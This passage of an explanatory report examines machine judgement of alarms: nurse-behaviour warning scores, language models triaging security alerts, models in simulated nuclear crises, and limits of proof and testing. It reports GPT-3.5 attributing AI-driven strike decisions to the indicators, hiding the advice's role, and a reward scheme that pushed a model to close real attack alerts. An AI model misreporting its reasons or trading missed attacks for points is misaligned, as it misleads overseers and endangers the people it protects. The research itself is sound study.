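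A third group of units, with the same icon and training but a score based on vital signs, could have separated these effects. If its patients had done as well as those in the CONCERN units, the display and training would have explained most of the benefit. If they had done worse, the difference would probably have come from the CONCERN score's use of nurses' behaviour. Another group could have used Romero-Brufau and colleagues' simple worry score, to test whether detecting nurses' concern requires machine learning.

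The trial could also have changed the behaviour that CONCERN measures. Nurses who know that extra checks can turn an icon red might make more of them to get a doctor's attention, or fewer to avoid a fuss. The original plan allowed the researchers to update the model every three months in case record-keeping changed. After checking results from the first health system, they decided no update was necessary and used the same version throughout.

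### Combining nurses' behaviour with vital signs

Two studies published in 2026 tested whether adding staff behaviour to standard measurements improves predictions. Both used past records, so they can show how well a model predicts but not whether its predictions help patients.

In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) studied 63,285 intensive-care patients from a database covering 208 American hospitals. They used three models to predict, 12 hours ahead, which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest. The first used a standard score based on blood pressure, pulse, breathing, temperature and consciousness. The second used only how often staff had recorded observations over 24 hours, and the third combined the two.

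They judged the models by the F-measure, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and recall is the share of real deteriorations that the model catches. The formula is:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect model scores 1. To score well, a model needs both high precision, which it would lose by flagging everyone, and high recall, which it would lose by flagging only one obvious case.

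| Model | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 12% | 24% | 0.16 |
| Nurses' behaviour | 19% | 23% | 0.19 |
| Both | 26% | 28% | 0.25 |

Among 1,000 patients, of whom 27 would deteriorate, the vital-sign score would send about 54 alerts and catch 6 or 7 of the 27. The combined model would send about 29 alerts and catch 7 or 8. Both would miss most of the patients in danger, so the main benefit of the combined model is fewer false alarms.

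However, the comparison favours the combined model, because the vital-sign score was a fixed rule with a standard threshold, while Wan and colleagues trained the other two models on patient data. Some of the improvement from 0.16 to 0.25 may have come from training, and a trained model using only vital signs would have been a fairer comparison. The improvement from 0.19 to 0.25 is easier to interpret because both of those models were trained. It suggests that vital signs add information to nurses' behaviour, but CONCERN's developers most need to show that nurses' behaviour adds information to vital signs.

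Wan and colleagues also tried models based on typical patterns in the timing of observations, such as a sudden burst of checks, but these models scored only 0.06. Their data lacked the time of day, which CONCERN uses, so this was not a test of CONCERN itself.

Messages between staff are another possible source. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) used about 1.5 million pager messages from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Their model took the ten most recent messages about a patient and estimated the risk of an emergency-team call, an unplanned move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. They removed messages from the last three hours before each emergency, because a model could otherwise score well just by detecting that someone had already called for help.

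They compared it with the Deterioration Index, a widely used score built into the hospital's record system. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve. If one patient who is about to deteriorate and one who isn't are picked at random, this area is the chance that the model gives the first patient the higher risk. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. For emergencies within 12 hours, the results were:

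- 0.724 for messages alone
- 0.773 for the Deterioration Index
- 0.797 for the two combined

The messages predicted emergencies less well than the index but seem to have improved predictions when combined with it. The two sets of predictions were only moderately correlated, so they probably reflected different signs of trouble. The gain from 0.773 to 0.797 is small, though, and the margins of error overlap. At the thresholds the researchers chose, the share of correct alerts rose from about 4% to 10%, and the share of emergencies caught rose from 17% to 25%. Some of this gain may have come from fitting the combined model to Vanderbilt's own patients, which nobody had done for the index.

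### A signal that nurses have to produce

CONCERN detects concern that nurses have formed themselves. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues write that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk, and that the system makes this visible to the rest of the team. Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and the information they enter.

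If shivering made the nurse in the heart-alert example return more often, CONCERN could learn that frequent visits are informative. It would not learn to recognise shivering, and it could not assess a patient whom no nurse had visited. Like learning to defer, CONCERN relies on the nurse's judgement, but it never has to interrupt the nurse with a question.

The signal would weaken if nurses had less time to watch patients, and this could be hard to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of patients on a ward will deteriorate within a day, and that nurses make extra checks on 60% of them and on 5% of the others. A patient who gets no extra checks then has a 1.3% chance of deteriorating. If the ward loses staff, nurses may make extra checks on only 20% of the patients who will deteriorate and 2% of the others. The chance for a patient with no extra checks rises to 2.5%, but a system that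 relied on these checks would still show a green icon.

The trial gives some reassurance on this point. It ran during the pandemic, when many hospitals were short of nurses, and patients in the CONCERN units still did better. But it did not test what happens when a hospital relies on the score for years, or uses it to justify employing fewer nurses.

Better technology could also weaken the signal, because monitors that send readings straight to the record reduce the number that nurses enter by hand. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues expect nurses to add more comments instead, and plan to adapt the model. Rossetti also chairs a campaign by AMIA, a medical informatics association, to reduce the time clinicians spend on records. If it succeeds, nurses may have more time for patients but record fewer signs of their concern. Some nurses also enter several hours of observations at once, often because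 they are busy, so a score can be out of date when the ward is busiest.

Pager messages have similar gaps. In Arvelo and colleagues' study, 54% of the deteriorations had no new message in the preceding six hours, and 13% had none in the preceding 24. Nurses may still have been worried about these patients, since they can also telephone a doctor or speak to one in the corridor, but the model had no fresh information about them.

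A warning score can also discourage staff from using the judgement it depends on. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals for *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models for deteriorating patients*. The hospitals used a score based on vital signs, with fixed instructions for each level. Several nurses had seen staff suspect that a patient was getting worse but not act, because the score had not reached its threshold. One described having to tell staff that they could call the emergency team anyway.

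The interviews were few, and the nurses were describing what other people did. Some junior staff found that a high score helped them persuade a senior colleague to act. But if people hold back when a score is low, the problem could be worse with CONCERN than with a score based on vital signs. A failing patient's blood pressure will eventually fall whether or not the nurse trusts the score. With CONCERN, a nurse reassured by a green icon might check the patient less often, which would help keep the icon green.

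CONCERN has a partial safeguard, because it warns its developers if the amount of data falls below its usual level. This could reveal that a whole ward had cut back on its checks, but would be much less likely to reveal that one nurse had stopped returning to one patient.

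## Experiments: language models as judges of security alerts

CONCERN has to infer what nurses think from the traces they leave in the record. In computer security, much of the context for an alert is already written down. Logs show who signed in and from where, and other files list what each computer is for and what work the administrators have planned. A language model can read all of these, so security alerts offer a fairly direct test of whether a machine can judge an alert well once it has the context.

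### What a first-line analyst does

Large companies usually watch their networks from a security operations centre, where software collects logs from laptops, servers and other equipment and sends an alert when something matches a rule. A first-line analyst either closes the alert or passes it to a more experienced colleague. Closing a real alert can be much worse than wasting the colleague's time on a false alarm, because nobody may look at the alert again.

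The event behind a false alarm has often happened, and the analyst has to work out whether it is normal for the company. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on AI investigators, gives the example of a new service that appears on ten servers at once. If the service matches a request to install software, it is probably harmless. But if the company's staff install software before reporting it, neither an analyst nor a model would have a request to compare it with.

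Analysts are also short of time. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many leave nearly half uninvestigated. A model that makes mistakes may still be an improvement if nobody would otherwise investigate those alerts.

### A test in which the model must find the evidence

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test called ALERT-BENCH, which they assembled in four steps:

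1. They took four days of recorded logs from a network under attack. Among other things, the attackers searched a web server for hidden directories and for weaknesses in its WordPress software.
2. They replayed the logs through ordinary monitoring software, which sent alerts as it would on a live network.
3. They labelled an alert as an attack if it matched an event in the recording's list of attack events, and hid the labels from the models.
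4. They gave a model one alert at a time. It could search the surrounding logs, and then had to dismiss the alert or pass it up.

The sample contained 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. The researchers compared five common ways of using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- **Direct-Prompt** reads the alert, makes up to three searches and answers.
- **ReAct** uses the result of each search to choose the next one.
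- **Self-Consistency** runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- **Self-Refine** reviews its own decision and may change it.
- **Chain-of-Verification** writes itself some checking questions, answers them and then reconsiders.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best, with an F-measure of 0.744, but it dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text, scored 0.371 and dismissed 158.

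Missing evidence explains few of the failures. 199 of the attacks were caught by at least one of the five approaches, and only three attack alerts had a log entry that was otherwise identical to a harmless one. In the terms used for operators, most of the failures were in reasoning, including the choice of what to search for.

The recorded investigations show that the models often made the mistake of treating an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Across the five approaches, the models dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding nothing, and 211 of these (18%) were attacks. The share of attacks in the whole sample was the same, so these dismissed alerts were as likely to be attacks as alerts picked at random. The empty radar screens in the first minutes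 of Petrov's night were similarly weak evidence that there was no attack.

The models did worse when they reviewed their own work. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, of which 16 had been wrong and 79 had been right. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 mistakes and made 132 new ones. In most of Self-Refine's changes, the model had found no new records but interpreted the old ones differently.

The models also did not investigate more before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody checks dismissals. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

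Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, to avoid these mistakes. One copy of the model searches the logs and gives a verdict. A second copy, which sees the evidence but not the first copy's reasoning, checks for contradictions and gaps. A third decides or requests more searches, and it needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate one. With the same GPT-4.1 model, AIDA missed only 7 of the 225 attacks and scored 0.958. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the other approaches.

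Most of the improvement seems to come from better searching. On a subset of 300 alerts, the searching copy scored 0.917 on its own, and the full system scored 0.952. The copy that makes the final decision mainly prevented false alarms. In the main test, it overturned 31 verdicts, all on harmless alerts that the searching copy had marked for escalation.

Even AIDA's score on ALERT-BENCH is hard to interpret, because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have scored 0.989, beating AIDA. Nobody could safely have written that program in advance, because such errors can be harmless on another network. But an analyst who had spent a few days on this network might have noticed the pattern, whereas the models started afresh with every alert.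 In a different attack scenario with 337 alerts, AIDA scored 0.927 and missed one attack in 20, which suggests that its success did not depend entirely on those two rules.

The models in ALERT-BENCH also lacked much of the local knowledge an analyst has. Tsegai and colleagues note that some alerts stay ambiguous without records of people's roles, approved maintenance and each machine's purpose.

### False alarms closed, and attacks with them

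In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (November 2026) supplied more of that context and used newer models. Canale simulated a large company's network, based on what Google has published about its own, and included innocent events that resemble attacks, such as nightly backups and engineers dealing with an emergency. Ordinary software combined weak signals into 114 alerts over a day and a half. A language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, along with information from the company's lists of devices, services and software. The model could close the alert or leave it for an analyst.

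Of the 114 alerts, 49 were false, and in 59 the model could see at least one event from an attack that counted towards the results. The alerts covered 39 separate attacks, some of which triggered several alerts. An attack counted as lost if the model closed every alert about it.

| Judge | False alarms left per day | Attack alerts closed | Attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | none | none |
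| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, allowed to close only some alerts | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, able to investigate with tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Gemini 4 and flash-lite each removed about 90% of the false alarms, an excellent result if the only measure is analysts' workload. But Gemini 4 missed 12 attacks while closing about 44 false alarms, or fewer than four false alarms for each attack missed. Few companies would accept that ratio if their analysts had time to read the alerts.

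The context helped. When Canale removed the company's lists, the share of all attacks still flagged after flash-lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms. The models judged real evidence of an attack to be harmless. They did not invent evidence, since no answer cited an event that was absent from the alert.

Canale also trained a small open model on alerts with known answers, and this part of the study shows how a view of which error is worse can enter a machine unnoticed. After the model had learned from correct examples, a second stage of training gave it points for its verdicts. It earned 1 point for closing a false alarm, 0 for sending one to review, −1 for closing an attack and 0.5 for sending an attack to review. If the chance of an attack is p, then:

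average points for closing = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1 = 1 − 2p

average points for review = p × 0.5

Closing an alert earns more points on average whenever p is below 0.4. By the earlier formula, F ÷ (F + M), this means a missed attack counts as only one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary review. A model that learned to maximize its points would close an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack.

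When Canale tested the model on kinds of attack that were missing from its training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the attack alerts before the second stage and between 43% and 86% afterwards, across six separate runs. Canale hypothesises that the points caused this increase, but making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large gave mixed results.

Restricting the model's authority worked better than trusting its judgement. In Canale's recommended design, high-risk alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close other alerts only if it is at least 90% confident. Across three simulated networks, the software that runs before the model detected 127 attacks, of which only 25 depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of them and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, but it missed four attacks on three new networks. The design resembles learning to defer, except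 that a fixed rule selects most of the cases that go to people.

Some systems make the opposite mistake. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent missed only 14 of 475 real incidents but escalated 85 of 319 false ones. According to the paper, experienced analysts under time pressure typically catch 85% to 90% of real incidents and reject 70% to 80% of false ones, which would make the agent better at the first task and about equal at the second. But most cases in the test were real. If only 1 alert in 100 were real, an agent with the same error rates would escalate about 97 real alerts and 2,640 false ones out of every 10,000, so about 96% of the alerts it escalated would be false.

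*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used investigations from real companies and let models look up records of the users and machines involved. A single model's F-measure for alerts that needed action was 0.61 without these searches and 0.66 with them. Dividing the work among several specialised copies raised it to 0.78, but increased the time for a typical alert from 45 seconds to two and a half minutes. As in ALERT-BENCH, a better way of using records helped more than access to more of them.

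### What 99.7% agreement measures

Companies that sell such software report much better results. In August 2026 the security firm Stellar Cyber announced that people and its software had reached the same verdict 99.7% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour*, the figure comes from 124 days of trials in customers' networks. The software evaluated 138,475 alerts, closed 8,047 as false alarms and escalated 1,875 as real threats. The false alarms made up 64% of its verdicts, which implies about 12,600 verdicts in all.

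The figure measures how often the software and the analysts agreed. As with the hospital staff who override nine alerts in ten, that is different from how often either was right. If the comparison covered all 12,600 verdicts, there were about 38 disagreements, and these could have been trivial or could have included the most serious attacks of the trial. Several other facts would change what the number means:

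- whether analysts checked every verdict or only a sample
- whether they saw the software's verdict before reaching their own
- whether anyone later found an attack among the alerts that both had dismissed

Disagreements between an AI model and an analyst can be more informative than their rate of agreement. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafted verdicts for analysts in a security operations centre. On seven tickets, the assistant called the activity malicious but the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Only one of these was a clear mistake by the assistant. In that case, a computer had contacted a public website that shows visitors their internet address. Some password-stealing programs also contact such sites. The alert linked to background reading about one of these programs, and the assistant mistook it for evidence about this computer.

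In other cases, the analyst and the assistant had read the same lines, but the analyst closed the ticket because the network had already blocked the traffic. Whether blocked traffic makes an alert harmless depends on how the centre defines its verdicts, and counting disagreements would not settle that.

### Analysts who see a machine's verdict

If analysts see the software's verdict first, their agreement with it may partly reflect how easily they accept it. Antipov's article opens by claiming that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as those who worked without it. The claim probably comes from a randomised trial of a Microsoft product, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious.

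One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's verdicts with short explanations, and a third received the emails in the AI's order of priority without knowing that the AI had ranked them. The AI had judged all of the original emails correctly, so Bono planted two false verdicts in each queue. One labelled a malicious email harmless, with a plausible explanation borrowed or adapted from harmless emails, and the other labelled a harmless email malicious.

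| AI's verdict | Truth | Analysts wrong, with AI | Analysts wrong, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 46% | 17% |

The last row fits Antipov's claim, because 46% is 2.7 times 17%. It also fits the definition of automation bias, since the evidence was in the email and 83% of the analysts without AI noticed it. The AI's "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect on accuracy, and the differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Analysts seem to have checked the AI's "malicious" verdicts but accepted its verdicts that an email was safe.

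The analysts had reason to accept the AI's "harmless" verdicts. Bono had told them that 95% of those verdicts were correct, and they earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one. With those rewards, they should call an email malicious only if the chance that it is malicious is above 20%. An analyst who learned nothing from the email itself would put that chance at 5% and accept the verdict.

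The AI's help also prevented many false alarms. Among 20 emails that the AI called harmless, 19 of them correctly, its verdicts saved the average analyst about four false alarms and added 0.29 missed attacks, or roughly 14 false alarms avoided for every extra attack missed. This trade-off is much better than Gemini 4's in Canale's simulation, but still bad for a company that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

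Bono concludes that analysts add so little to the AI's "harmless" verdicts that they should not see those emails, and the product already closes them automatically, which saves a lot of time. But 54% of the analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict still caught the attack, and nobody would catch it if the software had closed the email. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the product, so an independent trial would be useful.

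Other experiments also found that AI improved people's work but sometimes misled them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025), analysts who used one company's AI on simulated cases worked 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with a language model did better at routine tasks such as spotting fraudulent emails, but sometimes followed its wrong advice on harder ones.

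### What practitioners trust AI to do

Security staff seem to recognise some of these limits. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveyed 536 people for its 2026 AI survey. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that respondents were comfortable letting AI classify threats or decide which software weaknesses to fix first. They were far less comfortable letting it confirm that an alert was real or judge whether someone's behaviour was unusual, the tasks that depend most on context. Two-thirds said AI had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than twenty times.

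The survey measures people's experience and confidence, so it cannot show how often the AI was wrong. Staff may also miss the most important mistakes, because an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out.

Some practitioners worry that language models replace false alarms with missed attacks. One interviewee in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Another argued that developers should bias the models towards false alarms, because a person can review and dismiss them. Moving the threshold this way would bring back some of the workload that the models were supposed to remove.

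### Knowing when a fact is missing

A good analyst who lacks a fact about an alert looks for it or escalates the alert. The ALERT-BENCH models often dismissed the alert instead. Even AIDA made this mistake in the second attack scenario. The copy that runs searches looked for a web address in the logs and found it only in the original alert. All three copies then agreed to dismiss the alert, although the attack was real.

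Asking a model how sure it is may not help. The small models that Canale trained gave 90% confidence for every answer, because all their training examples used that figure. A rule that let them close an alert only when they were at least 90% confident therefore never stopped them from closing one. Missing facts can also be hard to notice, since an alert may contain no sign that a maintenance plan exists. A company could test whether a model notices them by removing a decisive record from some test alerts and counting how often the model asks for the record or escalates the alert.

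### Models and false missile warnings

Researchers have also tested language models in simulated nuclear crises, but few of these tests resemble Petrov's problem. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios. In about half of them, the models had to say how far a country should escalate a crisis, and they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of those answers. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the results cannot show whether a model would recognise a false warning.

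Language models can be inconsistent judges. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. The models therefore lacked the consistency that helped Goldberg's formulas do better than clinicians, at least at the setting the researchers used, which allows some randomness. Canale's study turned this randomness off, and repeating the triage gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts.

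In a survey experiment much closer to Petrov's situation, 113 people, most without relevant expertise, faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had under two minutes to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment attributed to a military AI. After each of the first four, they learned what had really happened. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly safe, but the AI reported a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a strike.

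Without the AI's advice, 8.8% of people launched, compared with 31.4% of those who had seen the AI perform well in the earlier crises. The experiment also tested two language models in the participants' role, with ten runs in each condition. Neither model launched without the advice, but with it GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its output did not mention the advice and claimed that the indicators themselves looked dangerous.

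Both models are several generations old, and ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. The experiment also measured willingness to launch, which depends on how someone weighs the two errors as well as on whether they believe the warning. Still, the models had the same 25 indicators with and without the advice, so the advice must have caused most of the difference. A simple remedy worked for people, which was to let them see the AI make one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis. Of those who did, only 9.1% launched, almost the same share as among people who had no AI.

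## Proof and testing: how a machine's judgement could be shown to be good enough

Some people in the simulated North Korean crises trusted an AI because it had done well in four earlier crises, but four successes are weak evidence. Before relying on a machine's judgement, a hospital or government would want a proof that the program will behave as intended, or enough tests to show that it rarely makes mistakes.

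### What a proof can show

Brian Cantwell Smith concluded in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a mathematical proof could not have prevented the false alarm that the moon set off in 1960. Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox and Stanford, wrote the paper for a congress of doctors who campaigned against nuclear war.

To prove a program correct, engineers write two descriptions. The specification states what the program should achieve, and the program itself sets out the steps. The proof shows that any computer that follows the steps will satisfy the specification. Smith gives the example of a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B, where the specification is A × B = C. Its author expects 14 to produce 2 and 7. But a program that always answers 1 and C also meets the specification, so it can be proved correct and still be useless. If the author rules out 1, the program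 can answer −1 and −C.

The program and the specification both depend on a model of the world that leaves some things out. A proof compares the program with the specification, but it compares neither with the world. The engineers who built the radar at Thule had not thought about the moon when they wrote the program, and they would not have thought about it when writing a specification either. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call such proofs proofs of "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". A proof takes the requirements for granted, but the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

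Operators make the problem harder, because nobody can fully specify how a person will behave. Engineers can avoid this by specifying only how the machine responds to each of the operator's actions. But then, as Smith points out, they may prove that the system will raise the voltage on a certain wire without proving what matters, that it launches a missile only if an attack is real.

Smith also thought that real systems were too big for proofs, which at the time could handle a few hundred lines of code. Better tools have made this objection much weaker, but no tool can close the gap between the model and the world.

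### The Moonrise Problem

In *The Moonrise Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth agrees ordinary program verification would not have helped in 1960. But he thinks a different kind of proof could, in principle, cover situations the engineers never imagined.

Wentworth imagines a future model that learns to predict many kinds of data at once, including satellite images, radar readings and newspaper headlines. It would keep learning while in use. Nobody would have to tell it about the moon, because it would need to learn about the moon to predict the radar readings.

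Supervised training is the obvious way to turn this model into a warning system, but it would lack real examples of a modern nuclear attack. Engineers would label each past moment "attack" or "no attack" and train the model to predict the label. Wentworth thinks that Hiroshima and Nagasaki would be misleading examples. If engineers invented examples, they would leave out important facts about the world, just as they did when they wrote the specification.

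Wentworth would look inside the model instead. A model that predicts the world well probably has some internal variable for whether a nuclear exchange has begun, because so much else depends on it. The variable might be a pattern spread across the whole network. If engineers could find it, the warning system could read its value directly. To trust it, they would have to prove two properties:

1. **The variable belongs to a real pattern in the world.** Einstein's theory of gravity gives the same answers as Newton's wherever Newton's were accurate. Similarly, any better model that comes later should agree with this pattern wherever it has already predicted correctly.
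2. **Very different systems would arrive at the same variable.** Any system that predicts the pattern well, ideally including a human brain, should represent this variable separately from everything else. The model's variable would then match what people mean by a nuclear attack. Wentworth suggests that brain scans might one day confirm the match.

Wentworth's argument also needs the model to predict raw data well even in unfamiliar situations, which he assumes without trying to prove. His reason is that a model without that ability is probably not very dangerous yet. That may be true of AI in general, but it is a poor reason to trust a missile-warning system, which could be dangerous because it predicts badly.

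Wentworth also warns that the human concept may stop making sense in new situations, even if the model has learned it perfectly. For example, if manufacturers started selling vehicles of every shape between a car and a truck, the question "is it a car or a truck?" would have no good answer for the new vehicles. The concept of a nuclear attack could have the same problem, since people might disagree about whether a single explosion in space that destroys satellites but kills nobody is the start of a nuclear war. Wentworth thinks the system could detect that its concept no longer fits and call a human, but the operator would then have to judge the strangest cases, perhaps with only a few minutes left to decide.

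One reader asks whether the model actually contains such a variable, or whether the variable is only a convenient way for people to describe the model. If it is only a description, there may be nothing definite to prove. A proof would also leave two practical problems. First, even a perfect concept of an attack cannot supply missing evidence, and in the first minutes of Petrov's night the sensors had not yet collected the evidence that would have settled the matter. Second, the variable would at best give a probability, so somebody would still have to choose the threshold for acting on it.

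Wentworth presents this as a research problem and is not sure his list of properties is complete. At present, anyone who wants to know how often a machine is wrong has to test it.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that a machine judges n independent cases without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

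(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n when n is large

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. If the error rate were any higher, the chance of a perfect record would have been less than 5%.

| Cases judged without a mistake | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A machine that has correctly rejected ten false alarms might therefore still accept about one false alarm in four. Its record with false alarms is also no evidence of how it would treat a real attack, so that needs a separate test. To show that it wrongly dismisses fewer than 1% of attacks, it would have to judge 299 real attacks without dismissing any, or 473 if it dismissed one. No real attacks are available, so the first row of the table applies.

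The cases must also be independent. Three hundred alerts caused by sunlight on the same bank of clouds are not much better evidence than one, because a machine that gets the first right will probably get them all right.

Hospitals are much better placed to test a machine's judgement. The usual-care units in the CONCERN trial recorded 1,578 cases of sepsis, more than five times the number needed to show an error rate below 1%. Security companies can run tests by staging attacks on their own networks, though testing is expensive in both fields.

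The acceptable error rate depends on what the machine is allowed to do. The imaginary missile detector described earlier raises a false alarm about once every two years. If a government let a machine act on these alarms without human approval and would tolerate one mistaken launch in 10,000 years, the machine could mistake at most 1 false alarm in 5,000 for a real attack. Showing this would take 15,000 false alarms without a mistake, or about 30,000 years of waiting.

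### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers had this problem long before anyone considered giving such decisions to AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that a single copy would have to run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

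Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and found that its engineers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same pattern in tests of a military command system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

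Butler and Finelli mention an exception for programs that make few decisions, which matters for judging alerts. Flight-control software receives about ten inputs a second, so even a short flight gives it far more chances to fail than a program that makes one decision a month. If engineers can test each decision in a tenth of a second, they could show the same reliability for the monthly program in about 16 days. A program that judges serious missile alerts would also make few decisions, and a computer could run through thousands of test cases in an afternoon, but engineers lack a supply of realistic cases with known answers.

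Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be representative of real use. Their follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), says that faster computers have made long simulated tests practical. The doubt now is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is right.

Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a cautious kind of Bayesian reasoning that starts from how confident engineers already are in a driverless car because of how they designed and checked it. A simplified example shows how this could work for alerts. Suppose that engineers are 90% sure that a machine never dismisses a certain kind of attack, and assume that otherwise it dismisses 1% of them. After n attacks without a mistake:

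confidence that it never dismisses one = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 75 attacks instead of 299. But somebody has to justify the original 90%, and a country can't observe even 75 nuclear attacks.

Evidence can also go out of date. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a claim about reliability only if they use the same version of the software. A hospital that had spent a year testing a language model would have to reassess how much of that evidence still applied after the developer replaced the model.

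### How engineers tested ACAS X

Engineers have found a partial way round these limits for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about mid-air collisions. Like missile attacks, these collisions are too rare for engineers to test the warning system by waiting for one to happen. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that passenger jets collide in the air about once in 650 million flight hours.

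ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft is about to come too close. The older system, TCAS, does this with hand-written rules and assumes that both aircraft will keep flying straight. TCAS raises many unnecessary alerts. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that in some situations more than 80% of its alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

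The designers of ACAS X replaced the rules with a table of penalties. They gave a very large penalty to a near collision, in which another aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They gave small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of collision to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The designers therefore had to state how much worse a missed alert is than a false alarm. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the best action is sometimes to wait a few seconds and see which one ends up higher.

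The testing had several stages:

1. **Building a model of encounters.** *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (2008) describes how researchers used nine months of recordings from more than 120 American radars. They worked out statistically how pairs of aircraft move when they are close together, so that a computer could generate realistic new encounters.
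2. **Simulating the encounters.** Engineers compared the chance of a near collision with the system and without it. Because near collisions are rare, they could make dangerous encounters much more common in the simulation and then give each one less weight in the result.
3. **Replaying real flights.** They ran the new program on more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had sent an alert.
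4. **Flying planned encounters.** During development, test aircraft flew 279 scripted encounters, which also showed how well the simulations matched real flights.
5. **Trying it in ordinary service.** Pilots used the system across the United States for nine months, and the engineers then corrected parts of its alerting and tracking.
6. **Watching it after release.** The system broadcasts a message every time it gives an instruction, so regulators can collect and study these cases.

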